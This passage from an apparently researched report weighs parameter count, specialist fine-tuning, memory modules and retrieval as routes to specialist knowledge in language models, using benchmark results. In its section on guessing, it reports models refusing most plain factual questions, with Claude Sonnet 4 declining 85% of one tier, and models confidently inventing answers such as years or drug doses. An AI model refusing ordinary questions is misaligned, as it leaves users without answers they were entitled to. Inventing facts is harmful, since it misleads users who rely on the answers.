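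The win is narrow, however. The researchers took the nine of 67 constructions on which the small model did worst and trained a separate model for each. Scores rose on eight, though two of those stayed below 50%, and fell slightly on the ninth. The researchers give Llama 3 70B's scores for four of the nine. The small models beat it on three (79% against 50%, 69% against 64%, and 52% against 50%) and lost on the fourth (52% against 58%). Across all 67, Llama 3 70B scored 84%, while the small model scored about 75% before the targeted training. That training generally made little difference to its overall score.

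A specialist model for Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine, also narrowly beat a larger model. Gorugantu, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *AyurParam*, fine-tuned a 2.9B model on 4.75 million examples based on about 1,000 books. It scored 40.0% on nearly 15,000 exam questions, while Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 38.0%. Most of that lead came from the Hindi questions, where it was ahead by 4 points. On the English questions it was ahead by 0.7 points, which could be chance. The developers ran the evaluation themselves, and their main results don't include the 2.9B model's score before fine-tuning. Part of its advantage may therefore come from its earlier training in Hindi rather than from the Ayurveda data.

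*Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (Yasuno, 2026) reports a result that looks more decisive. Yasuno fine-tuned an 8B model on 715 questions and answers about Japan's technical standards for rivers and erosion control, which took less than half an hour on one consumer graphics card. The fine-tuned model averaged 2.92 out of 3 on 100 test questions. A general 20B model averaged 2.29, or 2.62 when given information retrieved from a database of linked facts.

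This is weaker evidence than it seems. Another language model graded the answers, apparently without a reference answer or the text of the standards. It was told to give full marks to accurate, specific answers that correctly cited details such as standards and chapter numbers. About 30% of the training examples covered which chapters belong to which standard, so the 8B model may have learned to sound authoritative without always being right. The plain 20B model also got stuck repeating a phrase in three answers, which lowered its average by a few hundredths of a point. On three questions with a single correct figure or threshold, the 20B model scored higher than the fine-tuned model.

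All three small specialists also depended on larger models for their training examples. GPT-OSS 120B generated the grammar passages, and Qwen3 235B generated most of the Ayurveda questions. In river engineering, the 20B model generated the training examples for the 8B model that outperformed it.

### Keeping specialist knowledge in a separate model

Another approach is to train a small specialist model and connect it to a general model whose parameters stay fixed. This avoids forgetting, and the same specialist can serve several general models.

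Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, call their version a memory. For each position in the domain text, a program finds similar passages and records which token came next in each. The memory learns to predict the resulting probabilities as well as the actual next token, so it imitates a search without needing one later. When answering, the system combines the two models' predictions:

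final probability = (1 − α) × general model's probability + α × memory's probability

In an invented example, the general model gives the right token a probability of 10% and the memory gives it 60%. With α set to 0.4, the final probability is 30%.

The researchers trained 1.7B-parameter memories for biology, law and finance and attached them to Qwen3 models of five sizes. The memories raised the average score across the three fields by 9.1 to 10.0 points at every model size. A 4B model with a memory scored 33.3, compared with 27.9 for a 14B model without one.

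Much of that gain comes from biology, where the training text came from the same dataset as the test. The plain models scored only 4 to 6 points there, whatever their size, and the memories added 14 to 18. Leaving biology out gives a more cautious picture:

| Law and finance average | Alone | With retrieval | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 20.6 | 19.6 | 28.3 |
| 1.7B | 27.1 | 33.1 | 32.6 |
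| 4B | 32.5 | 35.9 | 38.2 |
| 8B | 38.1 | 43.8 | 44.1 |
| 14B | 39.9 | 43.6 | 45.9 |

The gain is now 5 to 8 points, and the 4B model with a memory no longer beats the plain 14B model. The 8B model with a memory, which has about 10 billion parameters in total, still does. Retrieval does about as well as a memory for the 1.7B and 8B models.

Ordinary continued pretraining did worse. With the same computation, it improved the law scores of all four models tested (0.6B to 8B) but lowered the finance scores of three. A developer can't assume that training a model on more text from a field will make it better at that field's exams.

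Wei and colleagues also trained general-purpose memories. A 410-million-parameter model with a 6.9B memory averaged 37.3 on 17 tests, about the same as a plain 12B model. They conclude that adding memory is a more efficient use of parameters than enlarging the main model. But the memory started as a complete 6.9B model that scored 36.3 by itself, so it probably had most of this ability before it was trained as a memory.

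*Generation-Augmented Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a 1.7B-parameter specialist on 986 papers about catalytic materials and several thousand questions, then uses it to give a general model background instead of predictions. For each new question, the specialist drafts some background, and the system compresses the specialist's internal activity into four vectors that take the place of words in the general model's prompt. The score measures how closely an answer's meaning matches a reference answer.

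| System | Score |
|---|---|
| 8B alone | 57.50 |
| 8B with retrieval | 61.14 |
| 8B with eight trained prompt vectors | 67.10 |
| 8B with 1.7B expert | 69.11 |
| 14B with 1.7B expert | 69.19 |
| 32B with 1.7B expert | 69.33 |
| 8B with 4B expert | 69.37 |
| 8B with full fine-tuning | 70.15 |

Enlarging the general model from 8B to 32B added only 0.22 points. Li and colleagues conclude that a larger model uses the expert's notes better but can't make up for what a small expert leaves out. The results don't fully support this, since enlarging the expert from 0.6B to 4B added only 0.39 points. Nearly every trained system scored between 67 and 70, so there may have been little room for improvement from enlarging either model. Li and colleagues also didn't test the 32B model without the expert, so we can't tell from the table how much the extra parameters help on their own.

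The third row suggests that the score depends heavily on the form of the answer, because eight trained vectors produced more than 80% of the expert's gain and can hold very little knowledge of materials science. The expert's advantage is clearer in general knowledge, where fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the 8B model's average from 42.2% to 37.7%, while adding the expert instead left the average unchanged.

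A specialist component can be something other than a language model. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, molecules and protein structures, and found no evidence that language-based models can generally replace specialised designs. In one reviewed study, researchers removed the language model from three forecasting systems, and the much smaller remaining systems did as well or better. Rezaee alone selected the papers, and the review covers how models handle structured data, not how they store facts. Still, a hospital that wants to predict patient numbers or analyse lab results may be better off using a different kind of program instead of a larger language model.

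### What a fair comparison needs

Many claims that specialisation beats size compare a trained small model with an untrained large one. This mixes up two effects, because the large model might have gained just as much from the same training. Separating them takes four versions:

| Comparison | Small, general | Small, specialist | Large, general | Large, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy, 8B and 70B | About 74% | 80.9% | About 79% | 86.2% |
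| Domain memories, 4B and 14B | 23.3 | 33.3 | 27.9 | 37.9 |
| Grammar, 124M and 70B | 37.2% | 78.9% | 49.6% | Not tested |
| Ayurveda, 2.9B and 27B | Not reported | 40.0% | 38.0% | Not tested |
| River standards (out of 3), 8B and 20B | Not tested | 2.92 | 2.29 | Not tested |

With all four scores, one subtraction shows whether size changes the benefit of training:

(large specialist − large general) − (small specialist − small general)

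A positive result means the larger model gained more. The result is close to zero for astronomy and the domain memories, and about −2 points for the Basque models, whose developers also tested all four versions. In all three cases, the small specialist matched or beat the large general model on at least some tests, but the large specialist had the highest average. At least on these tests, the benefits of size and training are roughly additive.

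The four versions also need the same training text, but not necessarily the same number of passes, since larger models seem to peak earlier. Testing each version with and without retrieval would show whether training adds anything that a search couldn't. Another control is equal extra training on general text for both sizes, which Malaquias Junior and colleagues used. Without this control, some of the gain could come from practice with the language or the question format.

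Comparing a trained 8B model with an untrained 70B is still useful to someone who has to choose between them. Training the 70B costs far more, and outside developers can't freely retrain many of the best general models. A hospital making this choice should compare its trained 8B model with the best general model it can use, giving both the relevant guidelines and asking them to write full answers. The specialist astronomy model that kept up with a 70B model on multiple-choice questions fell far behind when it had to write full answers.

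## Does parameter count predict progress on specialist knowledge?

A hospital that plans to run its own model may want two forecasts. It may want to know how much better a larger model of the same generation would do today, or how much better a new model of the same size will do in a year's time. The answers can differ a great deal, and a simple equation separates them:

score = a + b × log₁₀(parameters) + c × months

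Here b is the number of points that come with a tenfold increase in parameters, and c is the number that come with each month of progress at the same size. Going from 8B to 70B multiplies the parameter count by 8.75. Since log₁₀ 8.75 is about 0.94, that step adds about 0.94 × b points.

### How fast small models catch up

The best-known estimate of progress at a fixed size is the Densing Law, which Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Densing Law of LLMs*. It rests on a measure called capability density:

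density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameters are the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. To estimate this, the researchers trained six small reference models, of 5 million to 830 million parameters, and fitted a formula for how prediction error on test answers falls as model size and the amount of training text increase. Most models that small only guess on the tests, so the researchers used stronger open models to link prediction error to test scores. They could then work backwards from any model's score to a parameter count. For example, the 2.4B model MiniCPM, released in February 2024, did about as well as Mistral 7B from the previous September with about a third of the parameters, which makes it roughly three times as dense.

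Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* summarises the later journal version, which covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months. At that rate, parameter counts shrink by a factor of 8.75 in

log₂ 8.75 × 3.5 ≈ 11 months

so the best new 8B model would match the best 70B model from 11 months earlier.

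This may not apply to specialist knowledge, because only one of the five tests behind the law, the general exam MMLU, is mainly about knowledge. The others cover logic, mathematics and programming. The law also describes record-holding models, and a typical new model may perform well below them.

Part of the trend may reflect longer training. The effective parameter count assumes a reference model trained on a trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 trillion, so it would count as denser than the reference even if Meta had otherwise copied the reference recipe. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, also ask whether developers are using more computing power to train small models. They also distrust a law calibrated on such tiny models.

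### Skills compress, but arbitrary facts don't

Bojie Li argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first posted in April 2026, that the Densing Law holds for skills but not for facts. One procedure for addition works for any numbers, and better training can find a more compact version of it. But the year a small museum opened can't be worked out from anything else. If 500 years are equally plausible, storing the right one takes about 9 bits (log₂ 500), however good the training is.

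Specialist knowledge includes both facts a model can infer and facts it has to memorize. A model that understands the kidneys can infer that some drugs need a lower dose when the kidneys fail, but it probably has to memorize the exact dose in the guideline.

Li wrote 1,400 short questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of difficulty, and asked 201 models to answer them from memory. The overall score is the average of the seven tiers. In 93 open models of 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, it rose by 15.9 points for every tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation (R² = 0.91). That implies about 15 points from 8B to 70B, but the gain depends on how obscure the facts are:

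| Tier | Example | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Norway | 7 |
| 3 | The year of the Battle of Hastings | 28 |
| 4 | The research field of the computer scientist Peter Druschel | 30 |
| 5 | The founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine | 22 |
| 7 | The country where Tadekho Hill stands | 2 |

Model size makes little difference on the easiest facts, which even small models recall, or on the hardest, most of which even the largest models miss. These slopes are averages over the whole range of sizes, so they don't show the exact gain from 8B to 70B in any single tier.

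Individual models can fall far from the trend. Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B scored like typical models about four times their size, while Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored like a typical model with 18 billion. Li suspects that Scout declines to answer too often.

To look for progress over time, Li fitted the equation at the start of this section to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Densing Law would imply 1.29. Li also fitted scores that developers had published on other tests:

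| Test | Mainly tests | Points per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder general exam | 0.82 |
| MMLU | General exam | 0.58 |
| Li's questions (93 models) | Obscure facts | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (10 models) | Obscure facts | 0.03 |

Small models improve faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. A medical or legal exam needs both facts and reasoning, so it probably belongs somewhere in the middle of the table.

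Li's data are compatible with slow progress. In this fit, going from 8B to 70B parameters adds about 14 points. At 0.13 points a month, 8B models would need nine years to gain as much. At 0.33 points a month, the top of the 95% confidence interval, they would need three and a half years. Both are far longer than the 11 months that the Densing Law implies. The score may also hide some progress because it counts refusals as wrong answers. If newer open models refuse more often, their knowledge could improve without raising their scores.

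The theory also allows a model to gain knowledge without growing. Li points out that storing skills more compactly leaves more room for facts. An 8B model already has plenty of room for one specialist field, and astronomy training added about 7 points at 8B without adding parameters. The number of bits each parameter can store limits how much a model can hold in total, but developers still choose what to put there. The lack of a trend may therefore mean only that developers haven't been filling small models with more obscure facts.

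### How the questions favour larger models

Li sorted the questions into tiers using six reference models, from Qwen2.5 0.5B up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the tier of the weakest model that could answer it. If a weaker model answered a question and a stronger one missed it, Li dropped the question as probably ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the candidates.

Some of those questions were surely ambiguous, but others may have tested facts that the smaller model happened to have learned. In an invented example, a 7B model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and a 32B model answers 55. The 32B model misses eight of the questions that the 7B model gets right. Dropping those eight leaves the 7B model with 32 of 92 (35%) and the 32B model with 55 of 92 (60%), so the gap grows from 15 percentage points to 25.

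The sorting also fixes the reference models' scores almost completely. The smallest should get everything in tier 1 right and everything else wrong, for a score of one-seventh. The next should get two-sevenths, and so on. Here is what that implies for the five open reference models:

| Reference model | Parameters | Score implied by the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 14% |
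| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 29% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 43% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 71% |

A straight line fitted to these data rises by about 17 points per tenfold increase in parameters, close to the 15.9 that Li measured. The slope therefore depends heavily on Li's choice of reference models and on the equal number of questions per tier. It shouldn't serve as a general estimate of how fast knowledge grows with size.

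Most of the other 88 open models fall near the same line, which the sorting doesn't guarantee. When Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from its score, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size. However, all of these models answered questions that had already passed the filter. On Wikipedia subjects that Giordano and Razniewski picked at random, the correlation between size and knowledge was 0.81 (R² = 0.66).

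The flat trend over time is better supported. Sturb and LawrenceC refitted the first version of the data without the open reference models, and again with separate baselines for each developer and each model family. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero every time. SimpleQA, whose questions Li had no part in choosing, also shows almost no change.

They also found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, including a quarter of those about researchers, who often share a name with someone else, and that the first version raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li has since removed 89 questions and stopped subtracting points for wrong answers. The new estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5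 to 15.1 trillion, which is too wide to be much use for working out how large a closed model is.

### A test where new small models beat old large ones

Both model size and time matter on KINA, a test of expert knowledge. The test, from *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has 899 questions from 261 fields, including engineering, medicine and law. Each question gives several statements and offers ten combinations of them as answers, so guessing would score 10%. A model has to judge all the statements together to find the right combination.

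These are the scores of the dense models in two generations of Alibaba's Qwen family:

| Qwen3 | Score | Qwen3.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 14.5% | 0.8B | 16.7% |
| 1.7B | 18.3% | 2B | 20.5% |
| 4B | 21.5% | 4B | 28.5% |
| 8B | 22.3% | 9B | 30.1% |
| 14B | 26.0% | | |
| 32B | 27.4% | 27B | 39.4% |

A tenfold increase in parameters adds 7.6 points in Qwen3 and 14.8 in Qwen3.5. For the step from 8B to 70B, this gives

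Qwen3: 7.6 × 0.94 ≈ 7 points

Qwen3.5: 14.8 × 0.94 ≈ 14 points

The same increase in size therefore raises the score twice as much in the newer generation. Extrapolating from Qwen3.5 9B's score with the older generation's slope gives about 34% for the 27B model, which scored 39%.

Jin, Liu and colleagues think better training data and methods may explain the steeper slope, but they can't rule out differences in fine-tuning. The format of the test may also contribute, because each answer depends on several judgements. As on CL-bench, the same improvement in each judgement adds more to a strong model's score than to a weak one's. If the format does contribute, the slope will keep changing as models improve and will flatten again near the top of the scale.

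Both figures for 70B are extrapolations, since the results include no dense model that large from either family. The Qwen3.5 figure of about 45% looks too high, because the family's largest model, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, scored only 43%.

Scores differ as much between model generations as between model sizes. Qwen3.5 9B outscored Qwen3 32B and two older models of about 70B parameters, Llama 3 70B (26.6%) and Qwen2.5 72B (23.0%). It was ahead of Llama 3 70B in medicine (28% to 22%) and law (30% to 21%), although the test has only 81 medicine questions and 65 law questions.

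KINA and Li's questions probably lead to different conclusions about progress over time because they require different amounts of reasoning. Recalling the year a museum opened takes almost none, while comparing several statements about a medical condition takes a good deal. Whether next year's 8B model will do a specialist job therefore probably depends on how much of the job is plain recall.

### How general training saves specialist data

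Newer models may also need less specialist text to learn a field. Marosi and Antal (2026) tested this in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* by withholding the training signal for one skill at a time. They kept the full text but ignored some or all of the model's errors on chosen tokens, such as chess moves that answer a check or the names of capital cities. Where they ignored an error, the model could still read the token but was not directly trained to predict it.

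They then compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else. Competence depended on f, the share of the chosen tokens that still counted in training:

odds = f × odds with all of them + (1 − f) × odds with none

Suppose a fully trained model answers correctly with odds of 9 to 1 (90%), and a model with no direct training with odds of 1 to 1 (50%). For a model with 30% of the training signal, the formula gives odds of 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.4 to 1, or 77%.

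The formula worked well for chess and for capitals in 7B models trained on web text. With 30% of the signal for capitals, its predictions were off by 0.14 on a log-odds scale, less than the 0.31 gap between two 7B models that differed only in their random starting point. For most of the other skills, the researchers had to adjust the formula to fit the results.

In the chess models, the contribution of the rest of the text showed no trend with model size. The delay from withholding 90% of the signal also barely changed between 10 million and 3 billion parameters. These results compare models with the same general prediction error, which suggests that a forecaster who already knows a model's error learns little more about these skills from its parameter count. Larger models may still learn more, because they usually reach a low error on less text.

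Missing data sets models back more as they get better. As the chess models improved, the odds of a correct reply in a model with no direct training fell from about 13% of the fully trained model's odds to about 1.4%. But when the researchers restored the training signal, the most advanced chess models needed less than 1% of the text that a new model would need to reach the same level, or 3–7.5% including a short period for restarting the training. In chess and web text, the amount needed fell about tenfold for every factor of 2.7 by which normal training would have raised the odds above that level.

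The models needed less text only for the withheld skill. The researchers also taught the chess models a scrambled rule, which was just as hard to learn from scratch but whose answers were not the moves that escape check. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much text to learn it as to learn the real rule. The researchers then removed nearly all text about the programming language Rust from a 7B model's training data, and the model later regained Rust in much the same way.

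This is encouraging for fields with little text, because a newer model should learn more from the same small collection. Malaquias Junior and colleagues likewise found that their largest model needed the fewest tokens to reach its best legal score. But this advantage depends on other text supporting the missing knowledge. If no sentence on the web named France's capital, a model could still infer it from the many reports about government offices and embassies in Paris. A dosing rule that appears in only one guideline has no such support.

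### Access to current information

More general training cannot give a model a patient's latest blood test results. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, argues that access to such information is a separate route to progress, with its own budget. Developers can spend on training a model, on computation while it answers, or on systems that find, store and deliver information to it. To find out which kind of spending produced an improvement, a researcher should hold two kinds fixed and vary the third.

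Qiu lists four ways context can fail: the information may be inaccessible, a summary may distort it, the system may not select it, or the model may receive it and fail to use it. A larger model mainly helps with the last.

This is an argument rather than an experiment, but it makes a testable prediction. As models improve, careful methods for selecting and arranging text should lose much of their value, while access to current information should keep it. The evidence so far is mixed. On CL-bench, methods that help a model work through supplied text helped strong models about as much as weak ones, which doesn't fit the prediction. On KINA, web search still helped the leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, gained the most, rising from 53.2% to 58.3%, while two settings of GPT-5.4 gained less than 2 points each. KINA mostly covers established knowledge, so it probably understates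 the value of search for questions about recent changes.

### Guessing when the fact is missing

A forecast of how many facts a model will know doesn't tell a hospital what happens with the rest. A model that admits it doesn't know a dose is much safer than one that invents it. Li measured this with

guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals)

On the three hardest tiers, the smaller models in Google's Gemma family guessed 89–97% of the time when they didn't give a correct answer. Size doesn't explain this, because OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 guessed 98–99% of the time, and the small versions of GPT-5 only 3–4%. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11%. Developers evidently have a lot of control over guessing through fine-tuning.

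Models with more knowledge can still make up answers. GPT-5.5 and its Pro version had the highest scores in Li's table of closed models, but DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that GPT-5.5 has trouble distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. In Roig's test with invented documents, the 70B Llama made up answers more often than the 8B.

However, caution can make a model less useful. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% on Li's questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%. In the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Sonnet 4 may well know most of what its predecessor knew, but a user who asks a plain question won't get the answer when it refuses.

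The error rate also depends on the type of question. Models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years but to fewer than 1% of those about capitals. Li attributes this to the fact that any four-digit number looks plausible as a year. Models may guess at drug doses for the same reason.

### What a forecaster should track

For storage failures, the most useful measurements are the parameter count and the score on short factual questions from the field, asked without reference text and scored with wrong answers and refusals counted separately. The questions should come from a source that doesn't depend on what existing models can answer. For a mixture-of-experts model, the total parameter count is the better choice because it fits Li's data more closely than the active count (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Sturb and LawrenceC note that the practical difference is smaller than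 these figures suggest, since the typical error in estimated size is 1.49-fold with the total count and 1.69-fold with the active count.

A forecaster should also estimate how often the facts that matter appear in the training text, which isn't the same as how famous their subject is. For well-known institutions, structures and places, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of those about founding years. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Similarly, a model may be able to describe a well-known disease in detail but not state the rule for adjusting its treatment.

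Progress on recall failures is best tracked by the share of stored facts that a model can produce when asked, measured with reasoning switched on and off, as Calderon and colleagues did. Parameter count predicts this share poorly. Reasoning raised the score in 18 of Li's 30 comparisons and added 2.3 points on average, but the effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. Most of the Pro versions of OpenAI's models, which use more computation on each answer, scored only about a point higher than the standard versions. Forecasting recall therefore requires specifying the model and its reasoning setting as well as its size.

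For application failures, the forecaster should give each new model the correct reference text and record the share of requirements it meets and the share of tasks it completes. The tools and instructions should be the same for every model, because a better agent program can raise the score as much as a better model can. The forecaster should also give release date more weight than for storage, because the skills involved tend to improve quickly at a fixed model size.

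The hospital should also separately record how long a new guideline takes to reach the model's prompt and how often the search finds the right section. If the search still returns last year's guideline, the model will give outdated advice even if it follows its instructions perfectly.
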